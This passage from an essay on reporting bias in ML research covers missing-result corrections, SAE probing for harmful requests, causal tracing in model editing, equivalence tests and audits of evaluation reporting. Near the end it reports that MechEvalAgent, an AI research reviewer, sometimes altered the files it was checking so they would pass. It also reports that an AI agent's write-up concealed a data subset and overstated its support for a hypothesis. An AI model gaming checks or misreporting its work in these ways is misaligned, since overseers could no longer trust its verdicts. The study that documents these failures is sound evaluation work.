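Here $\theta$ is the two quantities to be estimated, and $f(y;\theta)$ is the probability density of a result $y$ given $\theta$. The function $w(y)$ is the assumed probability that researchers report a result $y$. In the simplest version, $w(y)$ is 1 for statistically significant results and 0 for all others, so each unreported trial counts as a non-significant result of unknown size.

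They applied this correction to 12 trials of an epilepsy drug, only six of which reported how many patients became seizure-free. The ordinary average showed a significant benefit, but the corrected average was much closer to no effect and no longer significant.

In simulations with 15 or 30 trials, the correction removed the bias when $w$ matched the real reporting process. With five trials it only reduced the bias. When Saracini and Held removed trials at random instead, the correction made the effect look too small in the larger meta-analyses. They therefore recommend trying several versions of $w$.

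Williamson and Gamble (2007), in *Application and investigation of a bound for outcome reporting bias*, argue that correcting the bias is impossible without knowing the exact selection process. They prefer to calculate how large it could be. If $n$ trials report a result, $k$ don't, and all have the same standard error $\sigma$, the largest possible bias is

$$\frac{n+k}{n}\;\varphi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n}{n+k}\right)\right)\sigma$$

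where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution. They compared this bound with a worst-case method, which tries every set of non-significant results that could fill the gaps and keeps the most unfavourable one. In a cancer example, five trials reported deaths and four did not. The reported trials put the odds of death 30% lower with treatment. After adjustment by the bound, the odds were 4% lower, while the worst-case method made them 26% higher. Their simulations showed that the worst-case method consistently adjusted too much. The bound usually erred on the cautious side too, but with few and small trials it sometimes underestimated the bias substantially.

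These formulas work poorly for editing methods. The closest equivalent of $\sigma$ is the spread between models, and the six successful AlphaEdit scores have a standard deviation of 3.2. With $n = 6$ and $k = 2$, the largest bias would be about 1.3 points, a tenth of the actual bias of 12.7. The formula assumes that results are normally distributed, in which case the unreported ones should be only somewhat lower than the rest. But AlphaEdit's scores form two clusters about 50 points apart, and the six successes are all in the upper one, so their standard deviation doesn't reflect the gap. Bounds based on the lowest and highest possible scores are cruder but don't depend on the shape of the distribution.

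### Filling in a score

Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate, which assumes that the value exists. That isn't always true when a method fails. In an example from *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024), a statistical model has a best fit, but the software fails to find it. Similarly, if an editing script stops because Phi-3's matrices have different names, the method still has a score on Phi-3 that nobody has measured yet. But a method that needs attention heads has no score to estimate on a model without them.

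Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, studied how much imputation can affect a ranking. They reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival, in which some methods had failed in some of the repeated runs. They combined four ways of handling the failures with four ways of averaging, two performance measures and nine selections of data sets. Across the 288 combinations, eight methods came first at least once and four others came second.

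One of the four options averages only the runs that finished. Another gives each failed run the score of random guessing. Suppose an editing method finishes two of three runs with an average score of 94, and the unedited model scores 13. The first option gives the method 94. The second gives it 67 if the failed run receives the unedited model's score instead of the score of random guessing.

In their study, the choice of imputation usually mattered less than the choice of data sets or performance measure. That may not hold when whole cells are missing, as with AlphaEdit. The largest change in a ranking came from using the median instead of the mean. The median of AlphaEdit's eight scores is 98.35, so it beats Y by median even with both failures included.

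### Ranking instead of averaging

In *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) fill in missing ranks rather than missing scores. For each task, they consider every complete ranking that keeps the tested systems in their observed order. If A beat B and nobody tested C, then C can come first, second or last. They weight these three rankings equally, so C beats A with probability one third and B with probability two thirds. They then add these probabilities over all tasks and rank the systems by their totals, a procedure known as the Borda count.

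To test this, they deleted scores at random from real benchmarks and checked how well each procedure recovered the original order. Their procedure stayed considerably closer to that order than ranking by the average of the remaining scores. But missing scores do more harm when they are not missing at random. If a method has no score on Gemma-2 because it failed there, their procedure still gives it a middle rank on average, which would be 5.5 among ten methods, although it probably belongs near the bottom.

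Medicine has an older solution for results that are missing because of a bad outcome. Lachin, in *Worst-Rank Score Analysis with Informatively Missing Observations in Clinical Trials*, gives the worst rank to such cases, for example heart-failure patients who die before a scheduled exercise test. The same rule is reasonable for a known failure on Gemma-2, but too severe for a cell that is blank because nobody had time to run the test. For pairwise comparisons, Francis, Hatzinger and colleagues (2012) use a more elaborate model that covers both who wins and which comparisons are missing, so the reason for a gap can affect the ranking.

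Ranking also discards the size of a difference. AlphaEdit beats Y by less than ten points on each of six models and loses by more than 40 on the other two, so a pairwise ranking puts AlphaEdit first even when no result is missing. Eight models are also too few for a firm ranking. A method would have to beat its rival on all eight to be ranked above it with confidence, using the interval that Himmi and colleagues propose and an error rate of 5%.

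### Choosing between the remedies

The table applies the main remedies to AlphaEdit and Y, pretending that AlphaEdit's scores on Phi-3 and Gemma-2 are missing.

| Remedy | Assumption about the two missing cells | AlphaEdit | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of reported scores | They have the same average as the reported ones | 97.9 | 90 | AlphaEdit |
| Mean on shared models | The methods differ there by as much as elsewhere | 97.9 | 90 | AlphaEdit |
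| All compatible rankings | Either method is equally likely to win | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | AlphaEdit |
| Worst rank | AlphaEdit lost on both | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | AlphaEdit |
| Bounds | None | 73.4–98.4 | 90 | Undecided |
| Unedited scores filled in | The edits had no effect | 80.8 | 90 | Y |
| Zeros filled in | Every edit failed | 73.4 | 90 | Y |
| Number of models scoring at least 85 | Neither score reaches 85 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Y |

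A full table of scores for each model is better than any of these remedies, because readers can look up their own model and calculate whichever summary they need. Where cells are blank, the bounds are the safest addition, although they often don't settle the ranking. A pass count is easy to understand and treats a half-ruined model as a failure, but it depends on the threshold. If a pass required 95 instead of 85, AlphaEdit would pass on five models and Y on none. Filling in zeros makes sense as a stress test, but using the result as the main score would be unfair to a method whose developers couldn't afford two of the runs.

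In *Rethinking the handling of method failure in comparison studies*, Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2024) recommend using the score of a fallback method when a method fails, rather than imputing a score or discarding the data set. In the 2025 journal version, Wünsch and colleagues propose using the fallback that users would choose in practice. For an editing method, this could be putting the new fact in the prompt. If that scored 80 on both Phi-3 and Gemma-2, AlphaEdit with the fallback would average 93.4 and beat Y.

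The 93.4 would then describe a combined procedure, not AlphaEdit alone, and it would hold only if users notice the failure. That is easy when the code stops with an error. On Gemma-2, however, the code ran to the end and returned a damaged model, so a user would first have to test the model and restore the old weights. The comparison should also account for the work of testing.

### Averages that include too much

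A critic of AlphaEdit could make the opposite mistake and count cells that don't belong in the average, most obviously Phi-3. If the Phi-3 test was broken, the score of 48.85 doesn't measure AlphaEdit's performance, and the test could not have given a meaningful score for Y either. When Phi-3 is left out for both methods, AlphaEdit averages 90.4 and Y 90, so Y's lead of almost five points disappears. Alternatively, one can keep Phi-3 and treat its score as unknown. AlphaEdit's average over eight models then lies between 79.1 and 91.6, and the ranking is undecided.

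The exclusion rule in the example registration depends only on the unedited model, so researchers cannot use it as an excuse to drop bad results. When they exclude a model, they should exclude it for every method in the comparison and still report its scores.

Models outside a method's stated scope can distort an average in the same way. Suppose a critic tested AlphaEdit on Mamba and the diffusion model LLaDA and it scored zero on both. The average over ten models would be 68.2, and more models of that kind would lower it further. A Llama user would learn nothing new from the lower average, and it would not refute a claim that covered only left-to-right transformers.

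A high average can also be fair if it covers only the models a method was meant for. If AlphaEdit's developers had announced before any tests that it was not meant for models with Gemma-2's extra normalisation, Gemma-2 would not count against the claim. With Phi-3 excluded as invalid, the remaining six models would average 97.9, the same number that selective reporting produces. This would fairly summarise the announced claim, as long as the paper also gave the Gemma-2 result and the reason for leaving it out.

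## What a negative result establishes

A single experiment can show that AlphaEdit failed on Gemma-2-2B with one configuration, but it can't show that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) aren't useful, because that claim covers every task anyone might use them for. In two of the field's best-known negative results, one on SAEs and one on causal tracing, the evidence supports a narrower claim than "it doesn't work".

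### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs, published a post on whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They had no list of true features to check the SAEs against, so they reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious purposes later, they should already compete with simpler tools on some task.

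They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 new ones from other datasets. Many of the harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, text that tricks the model into complying, and two of the six jailbreaks appeared only in the test. Other prompts wrapped a harmful text in a harmless request. The user might ask for a word count in training and for synonyms in the test.

Smith and colleagues compared a simple tool, a linear probe on the full activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with probes that used only a few SAE features. They expected the sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

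They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

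Another check showed that the SAEs had lost relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This lowered the AUC by at most 0.0024 on familiar test prompts, but on unfamiliar prompts it lowered the AUC by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. A drop of 0.048 from an AUC of 0.999 means that a harmless prompt outranks a harmful one in about 49 of every 1,000 pairs instead of about 1.

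The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs lower priority for now. They wrote that the probing results alone would not have justified this decision, but other groups had found that SAEs fell short at removing knowledge and at steering, and convincing successes were rare. They expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour and did not advise everyone to stop working on them.

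On this task, the linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could match it but had no room to do better. Smith and colleagues had also used SAE features to clean the data. One of the best features responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Correcting this probably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison doesn't reflect the SAEs' contribution to cleaning the data.

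### Adding SAE probes to a set of tools

A parallel study looked for tasks where the simple tools struggle. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Besides ordinary conditions, they created four difficult ones:

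- Scarce data: as few as two training examples.
- Imbalance: as few as 5% of the examples in one class.
- Label noise: up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- Covariate shift: test texts that differ from the training texts, for instance in another language.

They used five standard classifiers as baselines, from logistic regression to a small neural network, and tried ten settings of each. To measure what SAEs would add for someone who already has these tools, they picked the baseline with the best score on validation data (examples held back for such choices) for each task and recorded its score on the test data. They then added SAE probes to the set, picked again the same way, and compared the two test scores. They call this method a "quiver of arrows". If they had chosen the best of many SAE probes by test score, a probe could have won by luck.

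Under ordinary conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. With scarce or imbalanced data, SAE probes came first on up to 40 tasks but still brought no average gain. Choosing a probe by validation score doesn't work when the validation data are misleading, so for noisy labels and shifted texts the study compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again the SAE probe had no advantage. One reason was that some features were narrower than their labels. A feature for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

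*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post by the two lead researchers (signed Subhash and Josh), describes how their early successes kept disappearing. Their first SAE probes used only the last token of a text and beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes could use all tokens, this rose to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. Once the baselines could also use the whole text, the SAE probes won on 8.7% of tasks. If the researchers had stopped at 19.6%, they could have published a modest positive result.

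Kantamneni and colleagues also note that, despite the large literature on SAEs, they knew of only two papers that had found SAEs did not help on a practical task. The tasks were separating geographic facts and removing knowledge about bioweapons.

### Objections to the probing experiments

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. The hypothesis concerns interpretable concepts in general, so a negative result should lower expectations of interpretability as a whole more than of SAEs in particular.

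A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on several failures, including known defects of SAEs such as missing features. If people are to justify SAEs on practical grounds, SAEs should help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. The team member would have accepted a score slightly below the linear probe's, but took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks granted that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's computation should now be more pessimistic.

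A reader of Subhash and Josh's post similarly pointed out that even an ideal SAE might do worse than an ordinary probe, because the model may not represent a concept at the chosen layer, or the concept may be a mixture of many simpler ones. An ordinary probe can combine hundreds of weak clues, while a sparse one can use only a few. Someone replied that the results matter little to people who want SAEs only for discovering features, but are disappointing to those who, like the replier, had hoped for wider uses.

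The objection is sound for the sparse probes, because failing a test that a perfect SAE could also fail doesn't show that an SAE is imperfect. But it doesn't apply to the DeepMind team's probe on reconstructions, which had every SAE feature available. A perfect SAE's reconstructions would have lost nothing, so the drop of 0.048 counts against the SAEs the team used. The objection also doesn't change the practical conclusion that someone who needs to detect harmful requests, and has labelled examples, should start with a linear probe.

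In the same discussion, Marks suggested making the test fairer by letting people read the feature descriptions and remove irrelevant features before testing a probe. A commenter pointed out that an SAE may have learned the model's own notion of harm, which could differ slightly from the dataset's. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request would suit such a feature better than predicting a human label.

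### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

In *Position*, a paper at ICML 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the failures with the successes. They argue that SAEs do badly when the user names a concept in advance, as in probing and steering, and well when the task is to find out which concepts matter. In one of their successes, an SAE breaks news headlines into features, the researcher selects those that predict how many clicks a headline received, and a language model describes them in words. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than rival methods, and raters found them more helpful. In another case, features similar to those of an SAE suggested that a model writing a rhyming couplet represented "rabbit" as the last word of the second line before it began that line. Further interventions on the model confirmed this.

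Peng and colleagues' distinction between using SAEs to discover concepts and using them to detect known ones is plausible. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, a researcher can check it directly against the texts, so an unreliable feature does less harm than in a detector. But Peng and colleagues drew the distinction after seeing which results were positive, and one of them, Movva, had also worked on the headline study. The distinction now needs a prediction that could fail, for example that SAEs will beat well-tuned rivals on new discovery tasks. The existing evidence is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find errors in a grammar dataset, then found that logistic regression could reveal them too, though the feature was better at classifying the mislabelled sentences.

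*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence, from artificial data with known features, that the failures come mainly from the SAE's dictionary, the set of directions in its decoder. Keeping the dictionary but replacing the encoder with a slower procedure that works out the active features afresh for each input did not close the gap on new combinations of features. The same procedure recovered the features almost perfectly when it used the true dictionary.

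They also tried a different way of learning the dictionary on real models. It beat one common type of SAE on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B, and on the tiny model Pythia-70M it beat probes on the raw activations. If this holds for larger models, the failures of 2025 came from the way researchers train SAEs, and describing activations by a few active features could still work. The random-baseline checks described earlier also suggest that current dictionaries are poor.

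A clear negative result on one use of SAEs has coexisted with growing interest in another. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from reverse-engineering whole models towards problems on which the team can measure progress. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research on SAEs has lower priority, but announces SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) attribute the release to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study complex, multi-step behaviour.

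### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The other, older case concerns ROME, which edits a layer chosen by causal tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew, then edited each fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved.

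If tracing were a good guide to where to edit, edits at a layer should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

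These figures need some care, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between that layer and the others, and there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this one comparison. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT and fine-tuning, with other measures of success, on GPT2-XL, and on the zsRE dataset. They also tried four other editing problems, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. Across these problems and methods, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

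That maximum came from a variant that Hase and colleagues call Fact Forcing, in which the researcher adds noise to the subject of the prompt, as in causal tracing, and then edits the model to give the true answer anyway. The relation was statistically significant (p < 0.0001) but too weak to help anyone choose a layer. Hase and colleagues add that the variant has little practical use.

Hase and colleagues' experiments refuted the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where causal tracing locates it. The experiments did not contradict ROME's success, or the finding that early and middle feed-forward blocks contribute to recalling facts at the last token of the subject. Hase and colleagues say that causal tracing has been useful. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add, which would explain why edits work at so many layers. They tested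 two models with at most 6 billion parameters, on short English prompts, and warn against extending the result to larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

Later work examined the reverse inference, from a successful edit to the location of a behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made.

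Some studies of other kinds of model find tracing helpful. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), layers with stronger tracing effects also gave better edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma 3. The traced layers scored better on four of five measures, most clearly on one measure of generalization (75.0 against 70.9). But the last three layers are a weak baseline, and a search over all layers would have been a harder test.

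These results are compatible with the older one. Tracing may identify a good region on average without showing that different facts need different layers. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly. They cite Hase and colleagues on this point, and they chose which layers to edit by testing them.

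### Scope, effort and amount of data

The evidence a negative claim needs depends on what it rules out. Wang and Veitch argue that a successful edit is not enough to locate a behaviour, and one well-made counterexample can establish this. The claim that SAE probes don't help covers many tasks, so it needs a broad sample of tasks and a statement of what the sample leaves out. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the detection of named concepts in two models, mostly from the activation at one layer and the last token. Their results don't cover steering or the discovery of unknown concepts.

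The researchers must also have given the method a good chance to succeed. If a positive control fails, the experiment can't support any verdict on the method. Even when the controls pass, a failure means little if the researchers ran the method with poor settings. Smith and colleagues retrained their SAEs in several ways, tried between 1 and 50 features, and selected the features by two procedures, so one bad setting is unlikely to explain their negative result.

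Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison is less even-handed. They used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage on tasks where another layer represents the concept more clearly. When a reader of Subhash and Josh's post pointed this out, the reply was that the choice favours the baselines somewhat but probably makes little difference, though nobody in the exchange had tested it. But Kantamneni and colleagues also used test scores to decide which SAEs to include, which would have favoured the SAEs slightly. They acknowledge that more work might produce SAE probes that beat the baselines, and ask researchers to put equal work into the baselines.

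Finally, the study needs enough data to detect a useful effect. Hase and colleagues had enough, with 652 facts. At that sample size, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% interval of about −0.08 to 0.08, and a correlation of 0.08 would explain less than 1% of the variance. With 20 facts, the interval would run from −0.44 to 0.44, so tracing might still have been a useful guide.

Kantamneni and colleagues had less evidence on whether newer SAE designs make better probes. Across eight designs, they found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. The paper describes the result that way, but the forum post says that SAEs were not getting better. If each design counts as one data point, a correlation has to exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, the test would fail to detect it about three times in four.

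### An equivalence test

An ordinary significance test assumes that two methods are equally good and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. "No significant difference" means that the data don't contradict it, which can happen because the methods are equally good or because the study is too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test assumes instead that the methods differ by at least some amount $d$, and checks whether the data rule that out. Researchers choose $d$, the smallest effect of interest, before they see the results.

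Suppose a study measures, for each of $n$ datasets, how much the AUC changes when SAE probes join the quiver. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average change and $s$ the standard deviation of the changes. The test computes two numbers:

$$t_1 = \frac{\bar{x} - d}{s/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{\bar{x} + d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

The data rule out a gain of $d$ or more if $t_1$ is far enough below zero, and a loss of $d$ or more if $t_2$ is far enough above zero. If both hold, the two quivers are equivalent to within $d$. Showing only that SAEs bring no useful gain requires just $t_1$.

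In an invented example, $d = 0.01$, the average gain is 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.03. With 113 datasets, the standard error $s/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.0028, so $t_1 = -0.008/0.0028 \approx -2.8$. This is below the 5% threshold of −1.66, so the data rule out a gain of 0.01. With ten datasets, the standard error is 0.0095 and $t_1$ is −0.84, well above the threshold of −1.83, so they don't rule out that gain. The test is equivalent to checking whether the one-sided 95% upper bound on the gain is below $d$. The table does this for three studies with the same average gain.

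| Datasets | 95% interval for the gain | Upper bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.019 to 0.023 | 0.019 | No significant difference, and a useful gain is still possible |
| 113 | −0.004 to 0.008 | 0.007 | No significant difference, and no better by more than 0.01 |
| 1,500 | 0.0005 to 0.0035 | 0.003 | Significantly better, but not by more than 0.01 |

The first two studies could both report "no significant difference", but only the larger one shows that SAEs add too little to matter. The third would report a significant gain but support the same practical conclusion as the second. Fact Forcing is a real example of the third case, since the relation was significant but too weak to use.

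The same formula helps in planning how many datasets to use. If SAEs make no difference, a study with these figures needs nearly 60 datasets for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 0.01. With ten datasets, the chance is about 25%. Halving $d$ to 0.005 roughly quadruples the number needed, to about 225.

Not every negative result needs such a test. Smith and colleagues don't need one because they found a difference, with SAE probes performing worse than the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average improvement, so the upper bound matters for their result. They plot 95% intervals around their averages and write that SAEs bring no meaningful improvement, which leaves open how large a meaningful improvement would have been. Readers can choose their own $d$ and compare it with the upper ends of those intervals.

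### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

The choice of $d$ should reflect what a gain is worth to the user and what it costs. Training an SAE for a large model is expensive, so a team that would have to train one just for probing might want a gain of 0.02. A team that can download one for free might accept 0.005. The registration should specify $d$ along with the success threshold.

An interval also covers only the kind of variation used to compute it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two kinds of SAE on four text-classification tasks and computes 95% intervals by resampling the test examples. These intervals indicate how the result might change with other texts from the same four tasks, but not with a fifth task or another model. In the invented example above, each dataset counts as one observation, so the interval covers other datasets of the same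 sort, but not other models.

The average gain can be small even when a few datasets show large gains. If SAEs raised the AUC by 0.10 on 3 of 113 datasets and changed nothing on the rest, the average gain would be 0.003, well below most choices of $d$. Someone working on one of those three tasks would be wrong to dismiss SAEs, but to benefit they would have to recognise the task as one of the three before seeing any test results. Subhash and Josh ran into this problem when SAEs seemed to outperform the baseline on some very noisy datasets. They couldn't reliably pick the better method from the validation data.

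## Judging a published study and comparing it with others

Knowing how often researchers leave out models or settings helps a reader judge a published study. The largest recent audit of such omissions covers a related field, the testing of language models on practical tasks.

### What 18,574 evaluations left out

For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of research papers for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 records, they kept 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task, such as one in medicine, law or coding, and gave a numerical result. They used a language model to extract details from every title and abstract, and from the full text of 4,766 papers.

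Their registered measures included how often abstracts say whether a model's reasoning mode was on. Only 2.2% of abstracts on models with such a mode did. That sounds worse than it is, because researchers normally describe settings in the body of a paper. The full texts are more informative:

| Detail | Share of full texts that state it, where it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
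| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

Another registered measure was the share of abstracts that draw conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than about the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate this share at 52.5% (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%), and the odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% a year. An editing paper overgeneralizes in the same way if it tests two Llama models and concludes that language models can be edited reliably.

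Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best model available at the time of testing, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers give no evaluation date, so they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming 365 days lowers the gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the gap was 3.52 points. The papers did tend to test outdated models, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates.

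The rates in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit may not apply to model editing or interpretability, which they did not study. Editing researchers need access to a model's weights, which rules out most commercial models, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not record the settings that matter most in editing, such as the layer and the number of edits. They also stress that they measured what papers report, not whether the results are wrong. Their audit is a good reason to check a paper's settings and the breadth of its conclusions, but it doesn't show how many editing papers conceal failures.

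### Rerunning interpretability research

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, did look at interpretability. They built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a study's report and code, reruns the experiments and fills in a checklist. It checks three things:

- Coherence: whether the conclusions match the results, the code follows the plan, and the researchers justify their choices and report uncertainty.
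- Reproducibility: whether the code runs and does what the report describes, and whether a fresh attempt gets results within 5% of the original.
- Generalizability: whether the finding holds for at least one example on a new model and one on new data, and whether a new method works on a similar task.

They applied it to 30 pieces of research. Ten were human-written repositories, including those for ROME and function vectors. An AI agent had produced the other 20, half of them replications of known results and half answers to open questions.

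Checks on code quality failed 60% of the time. Seven of the 30 outputs (23.3%) failed the check on justification, and 24 (80%) did not report uncertainty properly. Those 24 were all 20 outputs by the AI agent and four of the ten by humans. Generalizability failures were less common and occurred only in human-written repositories, which often contain demonstration code for one particular architecture.

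The 60% comes from a group of checks that also cover whether code repeats an earlier computation or serves no purpose, so it is not the share of code that failed to run. MechEvalAgent and the human judges agreed on repetition in only 30–40% of cases. Bai and colleagues also ran each evaluation three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. If each run wrongly fails sound work 5% of the time and the runs are independent, this rule raises the error rate to 14%. When they used a majority vote instead, agreement with the human judges rose from just over 80% to 89.4%.

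The generalizability check is lenient because a single example is enough to pass, and the evaluator gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset. Passing it is far weaker evidence than passing on a list of models chosen in advance.

Two thirds of the sample came from an AI agent, so the overall rates are a poor estimate for published research. The human-written part is too small to give a better one. The ten repositories were not a random sample, and even if they had been, four failures out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

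One of the agent's reports gave a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that its code had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave a better result, 0.72, but a reader could not have known about the subset from the report. In another report, the agent wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although the circuit it had found scored −4.2% of the full model's performance. A human-written repository on erasing concepts from models lacked the code for two sets of experiments described in the paper.

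Reading the code can also clear researchers of suspicion. A human judge criticised one output for switching to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason, but the code switched only after another model failed to load.

Bai and colleagues compared MechEvalAgent with three judges from their own team, who each assessed a different part of the sample. It found 67 of the 87 failures the judges found, and 51 they missed. When it didn't run any code, its agreement with them dropped to about 45%. It also tended to avoid negative verdicts, and in early tests it sometimes changed the files it was checking so that they would pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to them. The judges needed an average of 3.35 hours for each human-written repository. Tools like this can help reviewers who don't have that much time, but someone should check the evidence behind each verdict.

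### When two studies seem to conflict

Gringras and Salahshoor found evaluation dates in 18.4% of the papers they audited, and compare this with an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, who found dates in 50.9% of 159 medical papers. Both figures can be right, because Ko and colleagues sampled only medical papers, all from the top tenth of journals. Gringras and Salahshoor found dates in 28% of their own medical papers, so the difference in fields accounts for about 10 points of the 32-point gap. They expect journal quality to explain the direction of the remaining gap, though the two audits also covered different years and extracted the dates differently.

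Studies of editing can seem to conflict for similar reasons. K S and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit worked very well on Qwen2.5, while Anand found that it ruined Qwen2.5. To find out whether they really disagree, a reader can line up the two studies step by step:

1. Compare the exact checkpoints. K S and Hariharan edited the model with 3 billion parameters, Anand the one with 7 billion.
2. Look for scores after the same number of edits. K S and Hariharan made 2,000 edits and Anand 1,000. If a paper gives scores at several points, use the point closest to the other study.
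3. Compare only scores on the same metric. Both studies found that nearly all edits succeeded. They seem to conflict only if one sets Anand's MMLU score of 27.5% against K S and Hariharan's editing scores.
4. Check how much tuning each model received, and whether the researchers changed the method. K S and Hariharan chose their own settings for Qwen2.5, and Anand estimated AlphaEdit's key statistics from a fifth of the usual number of samples.
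5. See which models each study excluded and why, then recalculate any averages on the models they share. If results may have influenced the exclusions, calculate bounds for the missing scores as well.

Here the second and third steps resolve the contradiction. AlphaEdit may keep its edits on both models and still destroy the larger one's general knowledge. Running MMLU on the smaller model after 1,000 edits would show whether it loses general knowledge too.

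Some conflicts remain. For AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B, K S and Hariharan report an efficacy of 99.25%, and *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* reports 88.89%. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the scores as fractions and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of facts. K S and Hariharan used 2,000 facts. Even if the other study had used only 500, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, far less than the difference of 10.4. The choice of facts is therefore an unlikely explanation. If the five steps turn up no difference in the set-up either, then one of the studies probably contains an error or depends on a setting that its paper doesn't mention.

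Any two studies differ in some way, so an explanation based on a difference in scope needs its own test. For example, if model size explains why AlphaEdit ruined Anand's model, then running K S and Hariharan's code on the larger Qwen2.5 should ruin that model too.

### Whether admitting failures costs credibility

Researchers have reasons to expect selective reporting. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argue that the field judges new methods mainly by their predictive performance, which gives researchers the wrong incentives. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that, across the sciences, journals may reject a negative result, writing it up takes time from other work, and other researchers seldom cite it.

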